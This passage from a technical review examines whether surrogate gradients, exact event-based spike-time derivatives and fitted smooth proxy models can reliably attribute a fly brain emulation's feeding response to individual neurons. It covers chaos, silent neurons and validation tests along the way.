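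Zenke and Vogels did find that the scale of h matters for training, and it matters even more for a brain. When they multiplied h by b and let the gradient pass through connections between neurons in the same layer, accuracy fell to chance, even with a single hidden layer. These connections form loops, and each trip around a loop multiplies the gradient again.

A chain of spiking neurons has the same problem. Suppose three neurons fire one after another, each driven by a single upstream neuron through 170 synapses. Silencing any upstream neuron in the chain costs the final spike. As before, treat each peak as one decision:

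| Upstream neuron silenced | Score at b = 1 | Score at b = 10 | Final spikes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that starts the chain | 62 | 0.04 | 1 |
| The next one | 15.7 | 0.12 | 1 |
| The one just before the last neuron | 3.97 | 0.34 | 1 |

The true effects are all equal, but the neurons closest to the stimulus seem most important with b = 1, and those closest to the readout seem most important with b = 10. An analyst studying the fly's response to sugar could conclude that the decision to feed happens early or late in the pathway, depending only on the slope.

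Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, measured how the surrogate's slope affects the gradient's direction. They computed surrogate gradients at several slopes in a spiking network with four layers of 64 neurons, and repeated the test 100 times. They used cosine similarity to compare each gradient's direction with that of a reference gradient from a very steep surrogate (slope 100). Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

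With shallow slopes, the similarity fell towards 0 as the gradient travelled deeper into the network. Van den Berghe and colleagues conclude that weight updates there become essentially random. The measurement doesn't quite establish that, because the reference is itself a surrogate, and a very steep one gives almost no gradient to most neurons. It does show that two slopes can produce unrelated scores for the same neurons, which is already a problem for attribution.

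In their training experiments, the slope made little difference when the network learned from examples. When it learned to fly a small drone by trial and error, shallow slopes or slopes that changed on a schedule roughly doubled its performance. They attribute this to noise in the gradient, which made the network try a wider range of actions.

Adversarial attacks use gradients to find small input changes that fool a network, so they also depend on the surrogate. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the surrogate's shape strongly affects how often attacks succeed, and that even the surrogate used in training is unreliable for attacks.

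### Tests on small spiking networks

Researchers have used surrogate gradients for attribution with some success. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Bitar et al., 2023) adapted saliency maps and integrated gradients to networks that classify images. The readout was the spike count of the winning output neuron.

Bitar and colleagues adapted integrated gradients because a spike can't be faded in gradually. For ordinary photographs, they brightened the picture step by step from black and converted each version into spikes. For recordings from an event camera, which produces spikes directly whenever something moves, they started with an empty recording and added a growing share of the original's time steps.

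They trained two small networks with surrogate gradients. One classified greyscale photographs into ten categories with 63% accuracy, and the other recognised hand gestures with 81.4% accuracy. To check the spikes' scores, they removed the highest-scoring spikes first and watched how fast the networks' performance fell. They also started with no spikes and added the highest-scoring ones first.

The results were good for gestures, where removing fewer than 5% of the possible spikes, chosen by integrated gradients, eliminated the network's original answer, and adding a similar number restored it. For photographs, adding about 5% of the spikes brought accuracy to around 50% on 600 images that the intact network classified correctly.

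The methods were also fast. The table gives the average time per photograph on a desktop computer. LIME and RISE are perturbation methods, which hide parts of the input and rerun the network. Spike Activation Map looks for closely spaced spikes and uses neither gradients nor weights.

| Method | Time for one map |
|---|---|
| Surrogate saliency map | 0.026 s |
| Surrogate integrated gradients, 50 steps | 1.54 s |
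| Spike Activation Map | 8.39 s |
| RISE | 13.27 s |
| LIME | 49.78 s |

When the task was to find important pixels rather than spikes, Bitar and colleagues' methods did not outperform the slower perturbation methods. The researchers suggest this may be partly because they turned spike scores into pixel scores by simply adding them up over time.

Bitar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did better in all their tests when they ranked spikes by the size of each score and ignored its sign. If the signs were reliable, we would expect the opposite, because removing a spike that counts against the winning class should help that class. They attribute the mixed results for signed scores to the fact that gradients describe only small changes. The surrogate could also have produced wrong signs, and the tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

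Spike Activation Map did worse than random choice at finding important spikes in the photographs, and reversing its ranking made it better than random. For gestures, the original ranking worked better than the reversed one. A neuron's activity is evidently a poor guide to its importance, and a method that works on one dataset may not work on another.

### Scoring spikes without gradients

*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) introduces Temporal Spike Attribution, a method that avoids the smooth function and its problems. It uses only the spike times, the weights and the voltages of the output neurons.

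The method first gives each neuron a level of recent activity. Every past spike adds to it, and the contribution fades at the same rate as the neuron's voltage. In one version, every time step without a spike also subtracts a little:

```
N(t) = sum over all time steps t' up to t of
         e^(−γ(t − t'))              if the neuron fired at t'
         −(1/B) × e^(−γ(t − t'))     if it did not
```

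Here γ is the rate of fading and B is the number of neurons in the preceding layer. The method multiplies these levels by the weights, layer by layer, from the input to the output. It then multiplies the result by the probability the network assigned to each answer. No step requires the derivative of a spike, so the user does not have to choose a slope for a surrogate gradient.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it on two tasks, training networks of three depths for each. In the artificial task, the network had to report which of two sensors was on. In the other, it had to recognise activities such as sleeping or having breakfast from sensors in two people's homes. Accuracy on the artificial task ranged from 93% to 98%. On the home data, accuracy averaged over the activities was only about 50%, compared with 9% for always guessing the most common activity.

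They then disrupted the highest-scoring parts of the input, one after another, and recorded how the network's accuracy fell. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve. A lower value is better because it means accuracy fell sooner.

| Task and network | Counting missing spikes | Counting spikes only | Spike Activation Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, shallowest | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Artificial, middle | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
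| Artificial, deepest | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Home sensors, shallowest | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Home sensors, middle | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Home sensors, deepest | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Counting missing spikes helped in every network. This is consistent with the artificial task, where a sensor being off is half of the information. Without this count, the method was not clearly better than Spike Activation Map in the deeper networks, even though it also uses the weights.

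Nguyen and colleagues also deleted everything with a score of exactly zero to test whether the network would still give the same answer. The version that counts missing spikes did almost perfectly, with results between 0.96 and 1. This is less impressive than it looks, because that version gives nearly every time step a nonzero score, whether or not a spike occurred, so there was probably little to delete.

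The method gets worse with depth. In the deeper networks, scores for a single sensor tended to flip between positive and negative from one moment to the next. Scores also became very small far from the output, because the method keeps multiplying by weights smaller than 1. Surrogate gradients fade in much the same way when the slope is too steep.

It also leaves out the threshold in the hidden layers, so its scores, like the shares in an attribution graph, can't show whether a spike depended on a particular upstream neuron. The fly brain has loops where these networks have layers, so an analyst would have to decide what B means and how many times to multiply by the weights.

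### A network that nobody trained

All the networks in these tests learned through surrogate gradients. A connectome-based emulation gets its weights from synapse counts instead, and nothing in its construction makes surrogate gradients suitable for it.

Gygax and Zenke set their networks' starting weights so that voltages would fluctuate by about as much as the distance from rest to threshold. This put many neurons close enough to threshold for h to be large. In the fly model, by contrast, most neurons, about 127,000, never fire during sugar stimulation.

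The fast sigmoid never reaches zero. For a neuron at rest, 7 mV below threshold, h is 0.016 at b = 1. That is small, but it applies at each of the 10,000 time steps in a second, and potentially to tens of thousands of silent neurons. An active neuron could therefore get much of its score from routes through neurons that never spiked. At b = 10, h at rest is 0.0002, and with the piecewise linear shape it is exactly zero at either slope. So shapes that are nearly interchangeable in training could give very different scores for a fly brain.

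The brain's loops are another difference. At about 8.3 ms per neuron, a signal can pass through some 120 neurons in a second. If each one multiplied the gradient by 1.1, the gradient would grow about 90,000-fold, and at 0.9 it would almost vanish. Training software avoids this by cutting the gradient at certain points or shrinking h, and networks that still fail to learn never get published as working examples. An analyst studying a fly brain can't discard it when its gradients explode. Shortening the time window helps, but it also changes the question the analysis answers.

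The theory suggests that one principled way to choose the slope is to match it to the firing noise of real neurons. Gygax and Zenke note that recordings can constrain this noise. If a future emulation included firing noise measured in the animal, the analyst could no longer choose the smooth function freely, but the errors in deeper networks would remain.

Adding noise to an existing emulation just to justify a surrogate is riskier. In another of Gygax and Zenke's experiments, networks trained with noise to recognise spoken digits worked equally well without it, but those trained without noise did badly once it was added. The fly model should be silent at rest. If its neurons fired at random with a sigmoid steepness of 1 per mV, a resting neuron would have about a 0.09% chance of firing in each 0.1 ms step, or roughly nine spikes per second. At 2 per mV, the rate would drop to about one spike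 every two minutes.

Without measured noise, the analyst can at least test how much the choice of slope and shape matters. For the sugar response, this would mean computing the scores with several slopes, say from 0.5 to 10 per mV, and at least two shapes, using the same random input each time. Neurons that rank highly under all these settings are reasonable candidates to silence in the emulation. If a neuron's rank or sign depends on the slope, its surrogate score is not evidence either way.

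## Exact derivatives of spike times and where they stop helping

As long as a spike exists, its time changes smoothly with each weight, so ordinary calculus gives the exact derivative. A surrogate gradient, by contrast, depends on an invented smooth function. But the exact derivatives don't account for spikes that appear or vanish, and over long runs they can become too large to be meaningful.

### How far one spike moves

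A neuron fires when its voltage v reaches the threshold. If a weight w rises slightly, the voltage at the old spike time is a little above the threshold, so it must have crossed earlier. How much earlier depends on how fast the voltage was rising. Differentiating the condition v = threshold gives the formula:

```
dt/dw = − (∂v/∂w) / (dv/dt)      both taken just before the spike
```

In the neuron with 170 synapses, the voltage is rising at 0.29 mV per millisecond when it crosses threshold. Strengthening all the weights by 1% adds 0.07 mV at that moment, so the spike comes 0.24 ms earlier. The table shows the effect of lowering the weights by 1% instead, for stronger and weaker volleys.

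| Synapses in the volley | Spike time | Rise of voltage at the crossing | Predicted delay | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.3 ms | 0.82 mV/ms | 0.09 ms | 0.09 ms later |
| 170 | 6.5 ms | 0.29 mV/ms | 0.24 ms | 0.26 ms later |
| 162 | 8.6 ms | 0.05 mV/ms | 1.4 ms | The spike vanishes |

The formula breaks down only when dv/dt is zero, meaning the voltage peaks exactly at the threshold. Weights that produce this are so rare that a network has essentially no chance of having them. So a spiking network is differentiable almost everywhere if the readout depends smoothly on spike times or voltages. The time of MN9's first spike and the average interval between its spikes meet this condition, but its spike count doesn't.

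### Backpropagation from spike to spike

In a network, a weight can affect the readout through many neurons, so the analyst needs an efficient way to apply the chain rule. Wunderlich and Pehle (2021), in *Event-based backpropagation can compute exact gradients for spiking neural networks*, derived one for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with any pattern of connections. Their algorithm, EventProp, works like this when the readout depends only on spike times:

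1. Run the network forward and solve for the exact time of each spike. Store that time and the input drive of the neuron that fired. The voltage at that moment is the threshold, so the drive is enough to work out how fast the voltage was rising.
2. Give each neuron two backward signals, λ_V and λ_I. Up to a constant factor, they measure how much the readout depends on the neuron's voltage and on its drive. Both are zero at the end of the run.
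3. Step backwards through time. Between spikes, λ_V fades with the membrane time constant, and λ_I follows it with the synaptic time constant. At each stored spike, λ_V of the neuron that fired jumps.
4. For each synapse, read the receiving neuron's λ_I at every moment when a spike crossed the synapse. Add up these values and multiply by −τ, where τ is the synaptic time constant.

The jump in step 3 is where the threshold formula comes in:

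```
jump in λ_V = [ θ λ_V + Σ w_m (λ_V,m − λ_I,m) + ∂S/∂t ] / (T_m × dv/dt)
```

The first term in the brackets accounts for the neuron's own reset, where θ is the height of the threshold above rest. The second sums the spike's effects on every neuron m that receives it, through a connection of weight w_m. The third is the readout's direct dependence on the spike's time.

For the example neuron, the readout is now its spike time. Later spikes don't affect it, so λ_V jumps from zero to 1 / (20 × 0.293), or 0.171. Carrying the signals back 6.5 ms to the arrival of the volley makes λ_I 0.102. Multiplying by −5 ms gives −0.51 ms per millivolt of weight. The whole volley has a weight of 46.75 mV, so strengthening it by 1% brings the spike forward by 0.24 ms, which matches the threshold formula's result.

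Wunderlich and Pehle checked EventProp on two neurons in a row, feeding 100 random spike trains to the first and using the sum of the second's spike times as the readout. They compared the gradient with central differences, computed by nudging a weight up and down, rerunning the network and dividing the change in the readout by the change in the weight. The two agreed to within one part in ten million. They also trained networks with a single hidden layer, which reached 97.6% accuracy on handwritten digits. These results show that the gradients are correct and good enough for learning in runs where all the input arrives within a few tens of milliseconds.

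EventProp needs little storage because the amount grows with the number of spikes. If 400 neurons fired 20 times each in a one-second fly run, EventProp would store 8,000 spike times and 8,000 drives, while backpropagation through time would store about 1.3 billion voltages. EventProp has to store more if the readout depends on voltage throughout the run.

*SparseProp* (2023) proposes a faster event-based simulator for sparsely connected networks as a base for EventProp. In *Loss shaping enhances exact gradient learning with Eventprop in spiking neural networks* (2022), another group ran EventProp on graphics processors and moved from recognising handwritten digits to recognising spoken digits and commands.

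The fly model needs some changes to the published equations, although Wunderlich and Pehle happened to use the same two time constants. A fixed transmission delay is simple to add, because the algorithm can read the receiving neurons' signals 1.8 ms after the spike. Wunderlich and Pehle say that fixed refractory periods, adaptive thresholds and neurons with several compartments can be treated much like the original model. The reset of the drive g makes the backward calculation easier, because a fly neuron is exactly at rest after a spike and has no trace of its earlier input. Going backwards, the algorithm therefore sets both of that neuron's signals to zero at each of its spikes, then adds only the second and third terms of the jump to λ_V. The simulator would also have to solve for exact spike times instead of rounding them to the nearest 0.1 ms.

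### Credit that the exact derivative never gives

In the row for 162 synapses, the derivative predicts a delay of 1.4 ms, but the spike disappears. This failure is general. As the voltage's peak falls toward the threshold, dv/dt at the crossing approaches zero and the predicted delay grows without limit. Just below the threshold, there is no spike time to differentiate, so the derivative predicts nothing.

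A derivative therefore describes only the spikes already in the run. If a neuron never fires, EventProp computes a gradient of zero for all its outgoing weights, because step 4 has no spikes to add up. The gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, because its λ_V never jumps. In a run of the fly model with sugar, this would apply to about 127,000 neurons.

Zero is the right score for silencing a neuron that was already silent, because doing so changes nothing, but it is the wrong score if the analyst wants to know what stimulating the neuron would do. Inhibition is a worse problem, because the score can be wrong even for silencing an active neuron. Suppose an active inhibitory neuron keeps a second neuron from firing, and the second neuron would suppress MN9 if it fired. Silencing the inhibitory neuron could then stop the fly from feeding. EventProp misses this effect because it depends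 on a spike that didn't happen.

When the readout is a spike time, integrated gradients can be partly fixed by starting the path where the spike first appears. In the 170-synapse neuron, this happens when the weights reach about 95% of their full values. Scaling them from there to 100% moves the spike from 9.2 to 6.5 ms. The derivative is infinite at the start of this path, but its integral is finite and equals the correct shift of 2.8 ms. Completeness holds because the path avoids the baseline of zero, where the neuron has no spike time. In a whole brain, almost any path long enough to be interesting would cross many points where spikes appear or disappear.

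### Neurons whose spikes arrive gently

One way around the problem is to change the neuron model. *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Klos and Memmesheimer, 2023) uses the quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron. Above a certain voltage, this neuron's voltage rises on its own, faster and faster, and the neuron spikes when the voltage reaches infinity, which takes a finite time.

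In a leaky neuron, the voltage can level off just below the threshold, so a small change in a weight can remove a spike. In a quadratic neuron, the voltage is infinitely steep at the moment of the spike, so a small change in a weight can only move the spike slightly. As the input weakens further, the spike comes later until it passes the end of the run, so downstream neurons don't lose an input abruptly.

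Klos and Memmesheimer also found a way to include silent neurons in the gradient. After the run ends, they add a constant drive that forces each neuron to fire and use the times of these "pseudospikes" in the gradient. A neuron that was close to firing has an early pseudospike. They used this method to train a network in which almost no neuron fired at first, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on handwritten digits.

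Replacing every neuron in the fly emulation would change its behaviour, so an analyst doing attribution would be explaining a different model, and somebody would have to repeat the comparison with experiments. The exact solution for the replacement neurons also assumes a synaptic time constant half as long as the membrane's, but in the fly model it is a quarter as long. Pseudospikes, like a surrogate's smooth function, come from the method rather than the emulation.

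Detailed biophysical models are a more natural case because their equations contain no jumps. They describe how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes, and a spike emerges as a fast but continuous swing in voltage, so ordinary backpropagation works. Jaxley is a differentiable simulator built for fitting such models at large scale. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) and *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) both cite it. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) presents BrainPy, which covers models at several levels of detail and can train spiking networks with backpropagation. *Gradient Diffusion* (2024) instead computes derivatives forwards, alongside the simulation.

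Heart cells also fire electrical pulses, and *Differentiable Cardiac Electrophysiology Simulations for Dynamical State and Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes exact gradients through simulated heart tissue. The researchers used them to recover the tissue's parameters and starting state, so the method works for excitable cells with smooth equations. But even with smooth equations, a detailed neuron near its threshold either fires or fails to, and a derivative taken on one side of the threshold is of little use for predicting what happens on the other. An emulation built from such neurons would also need ion-channel measurements that a connectome doesn't contain.

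### How a small disturbance grows

Even if the analyst's readout is smooth and no spike appears or vanishes, exact derivatives can stop helping over a long run when the network magnifies small disturbances.

A single fly neuron can do this. Let 120 synapses deliver a volley, and let 85 others deliver a second one 15 ms later. The first volley peaks at 5.2 mV and starts to fade, and the second lifts the voltage over the threshold 4.6 ms after it arrives. If the second volley comes 0.1 ms late, the spike comes 0.21 ms late, because the remains of the first volley have faded further in the meantime. A chain of neurons like this would double a timing error at every step. (In a chain where each neuron receives one volley, the error stays the same size.)

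A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which two nearly identical states of a system move apart. Small differences grow exponentially if the exponent is positive, which makes the system chaotic, and die out if it is negative. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, compute the exponents of spiking networks by finding the matrix of derivatives from each spike to the next and multiplying these matrices over the whole run. A gradient contains the same product, so a positive exponent means gradients grow with the length of the run.

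For illustration, take an exponent of 20 per second and shift one spike by 0.001 ms:

| Length of run | Growth, e^(20t) | Shift according to the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 2.7 | 0.003 ms |
| 200 ms | 55 | 0.055 ms |
| 500 ms | 22,000 | 22 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 490 million | 8 minutes |

The last row is absurd, since the run lasts only one second. A real disturbance stops growing once the disturbed and undisturbed runs differ as much as any two unrelated runs. The derivative describes an infinitely small disturbance, which never reaches that limit, so the derivative keeps growing.

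Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, show the consequences in several simulators. In one experiment, they simulated a four-legged robot whose controller made random choices, and computed the gradient of the robot's performance with respect to the controller's parameters. Performance averaged over many runs changed smoothly with those parameters, but the variance of the gradients from single runs grew exponentially with the length of the run.

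They illustrate the problem with a one-line function, a broad valley covered in small ripples:

```
l(x) = 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1
```

With w = 100, the valley has a slope of 0.1 at x = 5. With the ripples included, the slope at any point nearby can be anywhere between −3.1 and 3.3, so almost none of these slopes is useful on its own, even though each is correct. Averaging the function over a small range of x removes the ripples almost entirely, but averaging the slopes at individual points takes about 50,000 samples to estimate the valley's slope to within 10%.

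Repeated contact often makes gradients less useful. In a test in *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a simulated chain hit a wall once and bounced away, and the spread of gradients across slightly different launches stayed steady. With a second wall behind it, the chain bounced back and forth and the spread grew. A disturbance in a fly brain can likewise travel around the brain's loops repeatedly.

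Metz and colleagues tried the usual fixes. Backpropagating through all 400 steps of the robot's run never produced a useful controller, and neither did capping the size of the gradient. Cutting the gradient off after a certain number of steps worked only for a narrow range of lengths, and it introduces a bias because it leaves out long-range influences. They also discuss "shadowing" methods, which compute derivatives of long-run averages in chaotic systems. These require the system to have settled into steady behaviour, so they don't suit a fly that has just tasted sugar.

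### Stable to a nudge, unstable to a missing spike

Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, found that a negative Lyapunov exponent does not guarantee that exact derivatives will help. They simulated networks of up to 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with random inhibitory connections and a constant input that kept them active. The firing was irregular, yet tiny disturbances died out because every Lyapunov exponent was negative, apart from the zero exponent that any such system has for moving forwards in time.

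Then they deleted a single spike. The perturbed and unperturbed runs separated exponentially, at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of inputs per neuron times the firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and ten spikes per second, that is 9,000 per second, so the difference nearly triples every 0.11 ms. The overall firing rate barely changed, as one extra spike elsewhere replaced the missing one.

Monteforte and Wolf explain this with what they call flux tubes. Each sequence of spikes has a narrow tube of states around it that all lead back to that sequence. A disturbance fades away unless it pushes the network out of the tube, in which case the network's activity diverges from its original course. The tubes get narrower as the network grows, by about a factor of three for every tenfold increase in neurons if the number of inputs per neuron and the firing rate stay fixed. *Statistical mechanics of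 phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017), a follow-up, also derives the distribution of tube sizes.

An exact derivative describes what happens inside the tube. In a network like this, it would be small, well behaved and correct, but it would predict almost nothing about the effect of silencing a neuron, because silencing removes whole spikes. This is a more serious objection to EventProp as an attribution method than exploding gradients are, because nothing in the output would show the problem.

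Spikes took effect instantly in Monteforte and Wolf's networks, whereas the fly model's 1.8 ms delay rules out separation in a tenth of a millisecond. Their neurons were also all inhibitory, while the fly brain has many excitatory ones. Engelken and colleagues found that sufficiently abrupt firing makes inhibitory networks stable, but that networks with strong enough excitation stay chaotic however abruptly their neurons fire. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether the fly model is stable or chaotic. Its firing rates wouldn't show this either, because rates hardly changed in Engelken and colleagues' networks when they switched between stability and chaos. Nobody seems to have published a Lyapunov exponent for the Shiu model.

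In *Using Dynamical Systems Theory to Improve Temporal Credit Assignment* (2024), Engelken and Abbott compute "surrogate Lyapunov exponents" for the smoothed backward pass, using a surrogate's derivative in place of the spike's. They report that these exponents predict the size of the gradients in tasks with long delays. They also adjust the network during training to keep the exponents under control, which makes learning faster and more reliable. Engelken's later conference abstract, *Controlling Gradient Dynamics for Improved Temporal Learning in Neural Circuits* (2025), describes the same approach. An analyst must leave the emulation's weights alone, so can use the exponents only for diagnosis. They could show in advance how long a time window a given surrogate can handle. But a positive surrogate exponent might come from the smooth function alone, so it doesn't prove that the emulation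 is chaotic.

### What one extra spike does to a pair of runs

Real brains also seem to be sensitive to single spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the whisker area of the cortex in living rats and estimated that one added spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. They took this as evidence that the cortex carries information mainly in firing rates, because the exact pattern of spikes would be too noisy.

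That sensitivity complicates comparisons between intact and perturbed runs. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, tested it in a detailed simulation of 31,346 rat cortical neurons. They saved the simulation's complete state and resumed it twice with different random numbers for its noise. The correlation between each neuron's voltages in the two runs decayed with a time constant of 11.5 ms.

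They then fixed the random numbers and added one spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, but more slowly. Runs also diverged when they differed only by a brief current too weak to move most spikes by even 0.05 ms. Within a few hundred milliseconds, two runs of a network like this differ in nearly every detail, whichever component the analyst perturbed, so a list of the neurons whose spikes changed would include almost all of them.

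Two runs with the same random seed can still use different random numbers for the same event. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation, each synapse drew random numbers in sequence as spikes arrived, so one extra spike used up a number and shifted the sequence for all later spikes. They got similar results with synapses that had no randomness, so the divergence between runs was not just an artifact of the shifted numbers. In the fly model, only the stimulus is random, so an analyst can avoid this problem by generating the input spikes beforehand and using the same ones in both runs. An emulation with noisy synapses should tie each random number to a specific synapse and time.

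Nolte and colleagues also show how to separate a direct effect from the network's reaction. They recorded every neuron's incoming spikes in one run and replayed them to each neuron in isolation, so a changed spike could not affect other neurons. In the version without noise, an extra spike then caused only a small, brief change in voltage.

### Do averages and short windows rescue the derivative?

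Defenders of gradients can reply that few people care about exact spike patterns. The readout is usually an average, and behaviour often depends on the first fraction of a second. The evidence largely supports them on readouts. Firing rates hardly changed in Monteforte and Wolf's networks, and spike counts in Nolte and colleagues' simulation varied much less than they would have if firing were random.

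External input also steadies a network. When Nolte and colleagues drove their network with spike trains recorded from a rat's thalamus during whisker movements, the population's response was almost the same from run to run, and a few neurons fired at almost exactly the same times. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports that in living mice, over 70% of spikes came within milliseconds of a whisker touching something. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is possible for a whole-number count. The fly model is silent until it receives input, so it probably resembles these stimulated networks more than spontaneously active ones.

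But a predictable average doesn't make the derivative of each run useful. Metz and colleagues' robot had a smooth average but useless gradients. In a spiking network, averaging exact derivatives over more runs also can't recover the effects of spikes that appear or vanish. A stable average does help methods that perturb the emulation and measure the average directly.

Short windows do help. Because of chaos, Klos and Memmesheimer limited their examples to ten membrane time constants, which would be 200 ms for the fly. There is no general rule for how short the window must be. *iGENE* (2026), which describes a differentiable simulation of turbulent plasma, similarly reports that the gradient is accurate up to some run length and then diverges, and that this length can only be found by testing.

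An analyst can run that test in the fly model by computing the exact derivative of a smooth readout, such as the time of MN9's first spike after the sugar arrives, with respect to a few dozen weights. The analyst then raises and lowers each weight by 1%, keeping the input spikes the same, and compares the resulting change in the readout with the change the derivative predicts, repeating this for later spikes until the two disagree. If they disagree even for the first spike, the most likely reason is that a 1% change is already adding or removing spikes upstream, and shortening the window won't fix that.

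## Fitting a differentiable proxy model to an emulation

A proxy model is a smooth model fitted to the emulation's activity. Its gradients are exact for the proxy, but how well they describe the emulation depends on the kind of model the analyst chooses and, even more, on the emulation runs used to fit it.

### What can stand in for the emulation

A deep network can replace a single neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict whether a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from rat cortex would spike in each millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, whose response to input depends on the local voltage, one hidden layer was enough.

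Their accuracy measure, the area under the ROC curve, was about 0.99, meaning that a millisecond with a spike scored higher than one without a spike about 99% of the time. This is less precise than it sounds because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, an average of about ten of the 999 milliseconds without a spike would still score higher than the one with it.

Deep networks like these suit emulations with detailed cells. A neuron in the fly model is just two short equations and a threshold, so replacing it with a deep network would gain nothing. Connecting many such networks is also awkward, because each one outputs a probability of spiking. Drawing random spikes from these probabilities reintroduces the yes-or-no step, while passing on the probabilities themselves gives the next network fractions of spikes, which were absent from its training data.

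Population-average models describe thousands of neurons with a few numbers, such as their mean firing rate and mean voltage. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews five families of these models. In the Wilson-Cowan family, researchers choose the response curves by hand, so the parameters correspond only indirectly to properties of the cells. The Montbrió-Pazó-Roxin equations are exact only under four conditions, none of which the fly model meets: an infinite population, quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, connections between all neurons, and excitabilities that follow one particular distribution.

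Derived models also need checking. Bossard and colleagues rederived one line of population models and found that its covariance equation, which later models had reused, was missing a term of the same order as those it included.

The main drawback for attribution is that an averaged model doesn't represent single neurons. For example, a model that averages over left-right pairs of interneurons can't represent the swaps that stopped the fly's walking rhythm.

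A proxy network can keep the emulation's wiring, with one unit for each neuron, but replace spikes with a firing rate that changes smoothly with input. Each score then refers to a particular cell. Flyvis, a model of the fly's motion vision, has this kind of structure. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) describes it as having about 45,000 neurons but only 734 adjustable parameters, because neurons of the same type share them. Its developers trained it to estimate motion in video, but an analyst could fit a similar network to a spiking emulation.

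This proxy loses the timing of input spikes. The 170-synapse neuron fires once for each of ten synchronous volleys a second, although its average drive is only 2.3 mV. A smooth unit could match this with a gain that turns 2.3 mV into ten spikes a second. But if each volley is split into two halves that arrive 30 ms apart, the emulated neuron peaks at 4.8 mV and stops firing. The proxy still predicts ten spikes a second because the average drive is unchanged.

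A general sequence model, such as a recurrent network, learns to turn a stimulus over time into activity over time without a built-in wiring diagram. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Conditioning Spiking Latent Variable Models of the Neural Response*, fitted a model of this type to recorded spikes from salamander retinas. It reproduced the intervals between spikes better than a convolutional network fitted to average firing rates. Its units spike, so an analyst who wanted gradients would need to substitute smooth ones. It also summarises the stimulus in 32 hidden variables that don't correspond to cells, so gradients through a model like this can show which part of the stimulus mattered but not which neuron.

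### The fitting procedure

For the fly's sugar response, the most suitable of these is the smooth-unit network, with the emulation's connections and their signs held fixed. An analyst could fit it as follows:

1. Run the emulation on a range of stimuli, such as sugar and water at several rates. Save the input spikes, every neuron's spike count in short time bins, and the readout.
2. Add perturbed runs. Silence, stimulate or replace single neurons and groups, using the same kinds of perturbation that the attribution will be about.
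3. Before fitting, set aside some perturbations for testing. Hold out whole neurons and combinations rather than randomly chosen runs. If runs with the same neuron silenced appear in both sets, the proxy only has to remember that neuron.
4. Adjust the proxy's free parameters by gradient descent to reduce its errors in both the readout and the internal activity.
5. Test the proxy on the perturbations it has never seen.
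6. Repeat the fit from several random starting points and compare the attribution scores.

The quantity to reduce in step 4 could be:

```
loss =     (error in the readout, intact runs)
     + a × (error in each neuron's activity, intact runs)
     + c × (both errors, perturbed runs)
```

The weights a and c set how much the internal activity and the perturbed runs count, respectively. With c = 0, the proxy learns only from correlations in normal activity.

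The test in step 5 needs a baseline. For most neurons, silencing has no effect on MN9, so a proxy that always predicts "no change" would be right most of the time. A better test is whether the proxy correctly predicts the direction and size of the change, using only perturbations that change the readout.

These tests are much easier to run in an emulation than in an animal. *simZFish*, for example, is an open-source simulation of a larval zebrafish with a body, an environment and visual input. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), from Google, uses it as a testbed for fitted models because researchers can observe everything in it and perturb any part of its circuitry.

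### Close values, wrong slopes

Suppose the fit succeeds, and the proxy's readout never differs from the emulation's average readout by more than a small error e. The proxy's slope can still be badly wrong. Take any smooth function f and add a ripple:

```
f(x) + e × sin(x / e²)
```

The ripple, e × sin(x / e²), changes the value by at most e, because a sine stays between −1 and 1. Its derivative is (1/e) × cos(x / e²), so it changes the slope by up to 1/e. Shrinking e therefore reduces the error in the value but increases the maximum error in the slope. With e = 0.01, the value is off by at most 0.01 and the slope by up to 100.

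Integrated gradients averages slopes along a path, which cancels most of this error when there is one input but may not when there are two. For example, suppose the ripple is e × sin((x₁ − x₂) / e²) and both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The ripple never changes the readout on this path because x₁ − x₂ stays at zero. But with e = 0.01, it adds 100 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 100 from the score of x₂. The scores still add up to the right total, so checking completeness would not reveal the error.

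Trained networks usually learn smoother functions than this, and errors this large are unlikely in practice. Still, a small fitting error is no evidence that the gradients are right.

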